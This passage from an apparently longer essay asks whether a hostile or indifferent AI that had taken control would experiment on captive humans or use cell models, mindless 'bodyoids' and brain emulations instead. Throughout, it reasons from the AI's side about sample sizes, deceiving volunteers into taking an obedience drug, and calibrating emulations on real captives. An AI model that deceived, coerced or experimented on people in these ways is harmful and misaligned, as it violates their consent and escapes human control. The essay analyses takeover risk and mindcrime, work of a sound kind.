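The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried to settle such disputes with a public competition. In 2025 it silenced 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results and asked contestants to predict the rest. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently outperform simple rules on all the competition's measures, and that the winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top*,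 a blog post by one of the entrants, argues that models with relevant data came close to the reliability of laboratory experiments for some effects. It also points out that gene activity is only a "fingerprint" of the cell's state.

In the harder 2026 competition, contestants had to predict the effects of silencing 300 genes in three kinds of cell, and saw those cells only in their normal state. According to 网易's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a team from the gene-sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.440, and the next six teams scored between 0.315 and 0.335. All seven started with results from real experiments on other cells and adjusted them to fit the new cells. They could do this because public experiments in other cells had already covered at least 277 of the 300 genes, so the contest tested predictions for new cells much more than for new interventions.

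Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a set of experiments on more than 200 kinds of cell. Two independent researchers came second by cleaning up and combining 222 public datasets. Even Xaira, a drug company that had trained a large model on 37 million cells, combined its predictions with real results before submitting them. So far, models have made experiments more useful but have not replaced them. But these experiments were on cells, and an AI with a large automated laboratory could run billions more without experimenting on a living person.

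On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind published the best results so far, in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model on 564 million cells and tested it in 32 ways, many of them involving drugs, genes, cells or patients absent from its training data. Repeated experiments never give exactly the same results, so they measured each model against the best score that this noise allows. CellGemma reached 49 per cent of that score, compared with 33 per cent for a simple average and 31 per cent for the best earlier model that covered as many kinds of intervention.

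The researchers also used the model to simulate the effects of 15,000 compounds on thyroid cancer cells, looking for any that would make the cells more visible to engineered immune cells. They tested some of the compounds it identified in the laboratory and found ones that worked. None of these had been in the training data, and their effects varied between cell lines. A model that recovers half of the achievable signal is good enough to choose which experiments to run, but not to replace them. It also predicts only what happens inside a cell, so it can't be used to tell whether a person would survive.

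### What still needs a whole body

Some effects arise only when organs act on one another, as when the liver turns a drug into something that harms the kidneys. Researchers have linked as many as eight organ chips, including a heart, liver, lung and kidney, but *From animal models to new approach methodologies* notes that each chip has about a millionth as many cells as the real organ. That may make it hard to detect substances that organs release in tiny amounts. Wangikar, Cherradi and colleagues (2026), in *A new in vitro rat liver platform capturing biological diversity*, write that no alternative method can yet replace animals on its own in testing whether a substance poisons the whole body.

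The immune system is even harder to reproduce, because it is spread through the blood, bone marrow, lymph nodes and gut, and a lifetime of infections has shaped each person's differently. This difficulty matters most if an AI fights a slow war against people, because the effect of a disease on its opponents would depend largely on their immune systems. The AI could learn a good deal from blood samples, records of past epidemics and donated bodies, but it could still fail to predict the effects of a new disease.

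Development before birth is hard to study because a drug's effect can depend on when the embryo is exposed. Thalidomide, for example, could harm an embryo during a few days and be harmless a month later. Researchers can grow structures from stem cells that resemble very early human embryos, but they can't grow a fetus. Old age is hard to study in organoids because turning an adult's skin cell into a stem cell removes most signs of its age, so the tissue that grows from it resembles a fetus's more than an old person's.

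Slow biological processes are a problem for every method. Ewart and colleagues needed six days to prepare each chip and seven more to test it, and running 870 chips didn't shorten the time each one took. A treatment meant to prevent dementia at eighty may take decades to test in people who are now fifty. An AI could check within months whether the treatment altered chemical marks in the blood that change with age, but someone would still have to wait to find out whether people whose marks looked younger lived longer.

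Amodei expects such delays to matter less than they seem. In his 2024 essay, he predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to confirm any benefit. By the sample-size formula, a trial of a drug that worked twice as well would need a quarter as many patients.

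His argument is convincing for treatments with large, quick effects. Kelly's older objection that cells respond at their own speed still holds for ageing and for rare harms that appear years later, because a better drug does not make either appear sooner. The 2026 cell competition partly supports Amodei, because two people working with public data finished ahead of Xaira, a much larger team with its own laboratory data, though far behind Illumina. It also supports Kelly, because every leading team needed existing measurements.

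An indifferent AI would have no reason to pursue most of the questions that take years to answer. It wouldn't care what a drug does to someone thirty years later unless it had committed itself to keeping people alive, and in that case it would have time to wait and could learn a lot by watching the people in its care. A hostile AI in a hurry would care mainly about the first days or weeks after exposure, and experiments on captives would answer those questions quickly and completely.

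### Bodies without minds

In March 2025 three researchers at Stanford University, Carsten Charlesworth, Henry Greely and Hiromitsu Nakauchi, proposed in *MIT Technology Review* that scientists might one day grow whole human bodies, which they called "bodyoids", that could not think or feel pain. Scientists would start with stem cells, alter genes so that the brain did not develop normally, and grow the body in an artificial womb. Doctors could then test drugs on it or take its organs for transplant. If this worked, an AI could study a complete human body, with its organs working together, without causing it to suffer.

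Nobody can yet grow a human body outside a womb. Jacob Hanna's laboratory in Israel has grown mouse embryos from stem cells without eggs or sperm, but they stopped developing after about eight days, less than halfway through a mouse's pregnancy. Hanna also founded a company, Renewal Bio, which hopes to use similar human structures as a source of cells for patients. Artificial wombs have kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks, but those lambs had already spent most of a pregnancy inside a sheep.

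It is also unclear how much of the brain such a body could do without. Babies missing most of their brain can still grow for nine months in the womb, but most die within days of birth. The lower part of the brain controls breathing, temperature and many hormones, so a designer would want to keep some of it. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that children born almost without a cortex, the brain's outer layer, still show signs of being conscious. If he is right, a body with only the lower brain might be able to suffer.

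An AI indifferent to suffering would choose between a bodyoid and a captive on practical grounds. Bodyoids would not try to escape or cheat, and fear would not disturb their hormone levels. They could also be genetically identical. If that halved the standard deviation between subjects, an experiment that needed 63 people in each group would need only 16 bodyoids in each. But identical bodies would show how only one set of genes responds. Two of the drugs in the liver chip study would have looked safe or dangerous depending on whose cells the researchers used.

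The main disadvantage is delay. An adult bodyoid would take almost twenty years to grow, unless the AI found a way to speed up growth without making the body abnormal, and developing the method would take many failed attempts. An adult without a working brain would also need a feeding tube, probably a ventilator, and constant movement to stop its muscles wasting away, whereas a captive can eat, walk and report symptoms. An AI with billions of captives and a war to win would have little reason to grow bodies that would be ready long after the war.

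A patient AI studying organs might find bodyoids worthwhile, but by the time they were ready it would probably have better options. It would already have chips and cell models far better than those of 2026, and an anaesthetised captive would provide most of a bodyoid's advantages immediately. Bodyoids would still be better for some long experiments, because anaesthetics can distort results. That advantage would be small to an AI that did not care which it used, so people could not rely on it to spare them.

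Bodyoids also can't show whether the drug for making people calm or obedient changes what someone wants, because they have no working brain. The AI could use one only to check that the drug reached the blood and did not destroy the liver. Brain organoids have living nerve cells that send signals to each other, but they have no memories and can't obey anyone. The AI could test the drug's mild effects on volunteers by telling them it was a treatment for anxiety. To find out how far it could change a mind before destroying it, the AI would have to use a living person or a model detailed enough to behave like one.

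## Simulated people as experimental subjects

An AI could also experiment on a model of a person detailed enough to respond as a real person would. It would not have to imprison anyone, but the experiment would still have a victim if the model could feel anything. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in different situations to learn about human psychology and society, and then destroys them. He called this "mind crime" (many writers now spell it "mindcrime"). The term covers any moral harm done to conscious beings inside a computation.

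Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often life on other planets gives rise to a civilisation that spreads through space, and so whether it should expect to meet one. Most of the victims would be animals, because the simulation would repeat the suffering of wild creatures over hundreds of millions of years. Sotala and Gloor also consider a superintelligence that cares only about people, which might mistreat any simulated mind it did not count as human. Mindcrime therefore doesn't require an AI that is indifferent to everyone. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, suggested that an AI might even mistreat simulated people to work out how to treat real people well.

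The legal scholar John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, considered mindcrime less important than the other disasters in Bostrom's chapter. That ranking makes sense for judging what could wipe out humanity, since harming simulated people does not threaten anyone outside the computer, but it makes less sense for judging how much suffering an AI could cause.

### How a prediction could become a person

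An AI might create such victims without planning any experiment. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an introduction to the problem on a website Yudkowsky co-founded, begins with a model of an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but one good enough for engineers has to include the airflow over the wings and the forces on the fan blades. As the predictions improve, the calculation looks more and more like a step-by-step simulation of a plane in flight.

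The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to predict a man called Fred:

1. The AI tries out many models of Fred and keeps those that best predict his behaviour.
2. The best models may work in roughly the same way as Fred's mind.
3. A model like that may be conscious while it runs. It need not be Fred, or even human, to be a person.
4. The AI is unsure what Fred is like, so it runs thousands or millions of versions of him. If Fred might be unhappy, some of the versions are unhappy.
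5. New evidence rules out some versions, and the AI stops running them. If they were people, it has killed them.

In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky compares modeling people to modeling the planets. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with combinations of circles that did not much resemble the real solar system. Later astronomers calculated the planets' movements moment by moment, so accurately that they deduced the existence of Neptune from small errors in the predicted path of Uranus. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI trying to model a human as accurately as possible would probably create a conscious being automatically, unless something in its design stopped it. He argues that an accurate model of him would say it was conscious for much the same reason that he does.

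The second step is the weakest, because a model can predict people well without working the way they do. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In its example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

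For everyday predictions, an AI could use something like the diary model or the coarse behavioural models described earlier. It would need a more detailed simulation to predict extreme fear or the effects of a new drug, and those experiments are the most likely to make a simulated person suffer.

### A test for what is not a person

Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called a "nonperson predicate", a test that a computer could apply to any calculation before running it. The test returns either "not a person" or "don't know". It can return "don't know" for a harmless calculation, but it must never return "not a person" for a person. Developers could then let an AI run only models that the test had cleared.

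A test that clears only an empty program would meet this definition but be useless. A useful test must clear models good enough for real work, and Arbital gives several reasons why this may be very hard. Philosophers disagree deeply about which programs, if any, are conscious. Approving a general type of calculation, such as the movement of bodies under gravity, is also not enough, because someone could in principle arrange enough moving bodies to act as a computer that runs a person. And an AI barred from the most effective ways of modelling people would look for the next best, which might create a person in a way nobody had foreseen.

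Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had no such test, apart from trivial ones. A reader asked why people had to solve the problem instead of leaving it to the AI. The reply was that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious along the way. Another reader objected that being a person may be a matter of degree, in which case no sharp test would be right.

Developers could avoid the problem by building AIs that do not model minds in detail. Either safeguard works only if the developers install it and the AI keeps it. An AI that had escaped their control might not care whether its models were people. It would choose the models that gave better answers or took less computing power, even if those models could feel.

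### Whether a simulation can feel anything

Whether experiments on simulated people would harm anyone depends on whether a computer program can be conscious. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, but concedes that this is "not entirely uncontroversial".

The philosopher David Chalmers has given one of the best-known arguments on that side. Suppose a surgeon replaced your neurons one at a time with chips that responded to every signal exactly as the neurons did. You would behave as before and say that you felt the same. If the chips could not support experience, yours would have to fade away or suddenly vanish without you being able to notice or mention it. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that your experience would continue.

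The philosopher John Searle argued, by contrast, that we should no more expect a computer simulation of a brain to have a mind than expect a simulation of a rainstorm to drench us. Supporters of integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, reach a similar conclusion because they think consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. The circuits of an ordinary computer are connected in much the same way whatever program they run, so on their view even a perfect emulation of a brain would have almost no experience.

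The main question is whether simulating a brain would produce consciousness, as simulating a calculator produces real addition, or only represent it, as simulating rain makes nothing wet. If a mind consists of the brain's processing, then copying the processing copies the mind. If it also depends on the brain's material or physical wiring, an AI could run a billion emulations that act terrified without any of them feeling terror. Chalmers's argument is strong against the idea that neurons contain a special ingredient. It is less decisive against integrated information theory, whose supporters accept that behaviour could stay the same while experience disappeared. No known experiment would settle the matter, because both sides expect the emulation to behave in the same way.

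In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023), the philosopher Bradford Saad gives about a 60 per cent chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress does not stop in the next century. By large he means tens of thousands of simulated minds or more. If they do become feasible, he puts the chance that nobody runs them in large numbers at about 25 per cent, including about 15 per cent for the case in which AIs take control and choose not to run them. Together these figures imply about a 45 per cent chance of conscious simulations on a large scale. He also estimates that, if such simulations become feasible, there is about a 40 per cent chance that people will run them in large numbers without believing that they are conscious. These are one philosopher's guesses, and they cover simulations for any purpose, including entertainment.

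### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain or a mouse brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an analysis that relies mainly on the 2025 report, divides the work into two tasks. One is to scan a particular brain and record which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. The other is to learn how each kind of part behaves, so that the recorded structure can be simulated.

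Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, which have about 140,000 neurons each, and models based on them predict some of the activity behind feeding and grooming. The largest densely mapped piece of mammal brain is a cubic millimetre from a mouse, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, scanning one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. An AI system reported in 2025 made the checking about 84 times faster, so the microscopes, rather than the analysis, would probably limit a superintelligence.

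Learning how a brain's parts behave is harder than mapping how they connect. A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each neuron responds or how chemicals such as serotonin change its activity, and most brain models leave those chemicals out. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be possible.

The closest thing to a human-scale emulation is a model of 86 billion neurons that ran on 14,012 graphics chips. Its builders estimated the connections between regions from brain scans, then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a volunteer's. Its signals across the cortex had a correlation of 0.75 with the volunteer's, but it ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain. It also did not reproduce any person's synapses, so it could not have anyone's memories. The model shows that computers can simulate that many neurons, but it is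 little evidence of whether a simulated brain would respond to a threat or a drug as a person does.

### The energy to run a person

An indifferent AI would still care how much energy an emulation used compared with a captive. A living person runs on about 100 watts of food energy. An emulation's energy use depends on how much detail it must include, which nobody knows. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated that the computing power required ranges from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail.

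Current AI chips perform roughly 10¹² simple operations per joule. Dividing an emulation's operations per second by this figure gives its power in watts. The table does this for three of the 2008 estimates, and shows how efficient a computer would have to be to run the emulation on 100 watts or 10 kilowatts. The higher figure is a fairer comparison with a captive if the AI has to grow food under electric lamps, because only about 1 per cent of the lamps' power ends up in the food.

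| What the emulation includes | Operations a second | Power today | Operations per joule to match 100 watts | Operations per joule to match 10 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1 megawatt | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 10 gigawatts | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| The cells' chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 10 terawatts | 10²³ | 10²¹ |

At today's efficiency, an emulation at the simplest of these levels would use as much power as 10,000 people, and one at the next level as much as 100 million. One at the third level would use about half of the energy humanity now uses. Testing a drug that makes people calm or obedient would probably require emulating at least some of the brain's chemistry, since such drugs work by changing it.

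Newer estimates are somewhat lower. Zanichelli and colleagues think that a simplified human brain would fit on a computing cluster like the one xAI built in 2024, which could in theory perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. They also calculate that updating each connection only when a signal arrives, instead of thousands of times a second, would cut the computing needed by a factor of about 100 or more. If that reduction applied to the first row of the table, the emulation would run on about 10 kilowatts today, the same as the captive fed under lamps. But their simplified brains could not form new memories, so they would be poor subjects for experiments lasting more than a few minutes.

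Physics limits how efficient computers can become. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and an ordinary arithmetic operation erases hundreds of bits, so a conventional computer can't do much more than 10¹⁸ operations per joule. That is enough for the first row of the table. In the second row, a simulation at that limit would only just match the captive who uses 10 kilowatts. The third would need very cold computers, machines that avoid erasing information, or a way of representing the chemistry that takes less computation. Hardware built more like a brain might be far more efficient.

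Captives also seem to take fewer resources than they do because they already exist. Raising a new person for twenty years takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ joules of food energy, enough to run a one-megawatt emulation for 17 hours. An AI that had killed everyone and later wanted subjects might find emulation easier, even with today's chips, if it had kept a brain scan.

### Speed, resets and copies

An experimenter can also do things with an emulation that are impossible with a living body. Given enough computers, the emulation could run a thousand times faster than a brain, so a year of isolation would take under nine hours and a lifetime less than a month. Each simulated year would use no more energy, since the computers would draw a thousand times the power for a thousandth of the time.

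The experimenter could also save an emulation's state and restore it later. A captive who has been threatened once will respond differently the second time, but a restored emulation would not remember the first threat. One scanned person could face a million different threats, each as if it were the first. If the emulation were conscious, resetting it would not undo what it had already felt.

With identical copies, the AI could also learn how the same person would have fared without the treatment, which it could not do with a captive. It could give a drug to one copy and nothing to another. The difference between them would be the drug's effect on that person, as long as the random fluctuations were the same in both simulations.

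This would greatly reduce the number of people needed. Most of the 126 subjects in the earlier example, where the effect was half a standard deviation, are there to average out differences between individuals, which copies remove. The drug may still affect some people more than others. If the size of the effect varies by half a standard deviation from person to person, about eight people, each copied once, would be enough. The AI would scan far fewer people than it would otherwise imprison, but it might run far more experiments because they would be easy to repeat.

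### Whether captives would still be needed

An AI can use an emulation in place of a captive only if the emulation is accurate, and the AI has to check that against real people. *Faithful simulation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses how accurate the emulation would have to be. A perfect match is impossible because brains are almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences grow. Small random errors may not matter, but small errors in the same direction can. If every simulated synapse released slightly too much serotonin, the emulation might become a psychopath.

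Yudkowsky also points out that checking the accuracy of simulated brains could itself be a mindcrime. An AI might create and kill millions of people by running millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each to see whether they behaved properly. He would prefer to check individual neurons and small pieces of cortex and trust that a brain assembled from accurate parts is accurate too.

In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano suggests having one AI build the model while another, equally able, tries to tell it apart from the original by its behaviour. The model is good enough when the second AI can no longer do so. But an AI can learn to spot the difference only by comparing the model with the original or records of it. To get that evidence for behaviour in extreme states, a misaligned AI might have to do to a real person whatever it planned to do to the model.

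Building the model creates a similar need. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passively recording neurons is often not enough to work out how they affect one another, so researchers have to switch particular neurons on and off and watch what happens. They can't do this neuron by neuron in living people, partly because it would be unethical and partly because nobody can safely get the necessary genes and light into a human brain. An indifferent AI would face only the technical obstacles. Learning how to build emulations may therefore be an AI's strongest scientific reason to experiment on living brains. Scott Alexander's curious AI first dissects a few thousand people and then simulates the rest.

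Even here, there are substitutes for experiments on living people. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning the rules that connect structure to function in worms, fish and flies, then applying them to larger brains. Researchers can keep human brain tissue removed during surgery alive and test it cell by cell, and they can also grow human neurons in a dish. In mice, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, so a scan can provide some of the data that would otherwise require an experiment. None of these methods would show how a whole human brain behaves after a person has lived in fear for a year.

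Tom Dekan argues in *AI Needs Us?* that the need for real people would never end, because people cannot be compressed. He uses the idea of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A truly random object has no program shorter than itself, and he suspects that the same is true of a human life. He also compares society to a game of billiards. Predicting the ninth collision would require including the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th would require including every particle in the universe.

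The billiards example is about predicting one table exactly. Captives would not help with that, because they show only how people usually respond, which approximate models can also predict well. Something that can't be compressed can still be copied, so Dekan's argument does not rule out an emulation as complex as the person.

Dekan replies that rough models miss small surprises, such as an invention or a shift in culture, and rare events that can matter a great deal. This is his best point. But the AI could search for rare events far more thoroughly by running an emulation a billion times than by watching a few thousand captives, and then check only the surprising results on real people. A commenter on his post objected that the desire to know everything would also lead an AI to turn people into computers to calculate more digits of pi.

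Another commenter agreed that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but expected it to have no use for them afterwards. The AI could run as many emulations as it liked, so only the size of the real group would limit its accuracy. By the sample-size formula, detecting an error of a tenth of a standard deviation in the average response would take about 785 real people for each kind of situation. A hundred kinds would take 78,500 people if each took part once, though volunteers or old records could cover the milder ones. The commenter also described an AI that calibrates by keeping real people on thousands of planets under artificial skies and watching them live. This would be mostly observation, but it would hold far more people captive than any laboratory.

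### Stored people

An AI that was unsure whether it would ever need people again could keep a record of them instead of keeping them alive. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might preserve human brains or store a description of how their atoms were arranged. They can't rule out that it would occasionally run emulations from these records in a controlled setting. The most plausible way they can think of for people to live on after a takeover is that the AI sells a copy of the records to aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes.

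Storage would not be much of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a raw scan of one human brain, detailed enough to show the synapses, would take up to 2.8 × 10²¹ bytes. Scans of all eight billion people would take about 2 × 10³¹ bytes. Stored in DNA at its theoretical density of about 4.5 × 10²⁰ bytes per gram, they would weigh some 50,000 tonnes, about as much as a large cargo ship. Current scanning methods kill the brain, slice it and photograph the slices. Having the scans would also remove one of the few reasons an indifferent AI might have to leave anyone alive.

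Records like these could also make the number of victims astronomical. An AI can hold only as many captives as there are living people, but it can run as many copies of a file as its computers allow. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. One millionth of that would be more than a billion times the number of people now alive. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom estimated that the matter and energy within humanity's eventual reach could support at least 10⁸⁵ operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives.

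Emulating people now takes far more energy than feeding captives, but the difference would hardly matter to an AI that controlled a star. About 117 billion people have ever been born. If they lived for thirty years on average, emulating all their brains from birth to death would take about 10³⁸ operations at the simplest level in the table, and 10⁴² at the next. With today's chips, the Sun's entire output would supply enough energy for the simpler emulation in about a quarter of a second and for the more detailed one in about 45 minutes. These figures exclude simulating the people's surroundings.

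An AI would probably want far fewer simulated people than these figures show it could run. An indifferent AI would stop experimenting on captives or copies once it had its answers. The number could be much larger if the AI wanted to estimate how often evolution produces a dangerous species, because that might mean simulating the history of many planets, or if it ran a million possible versions of a real person for every prediction about them. But if the AI had killed everyone, it would have no real people to predict, and its models of aliens might be too simple to feel anything.
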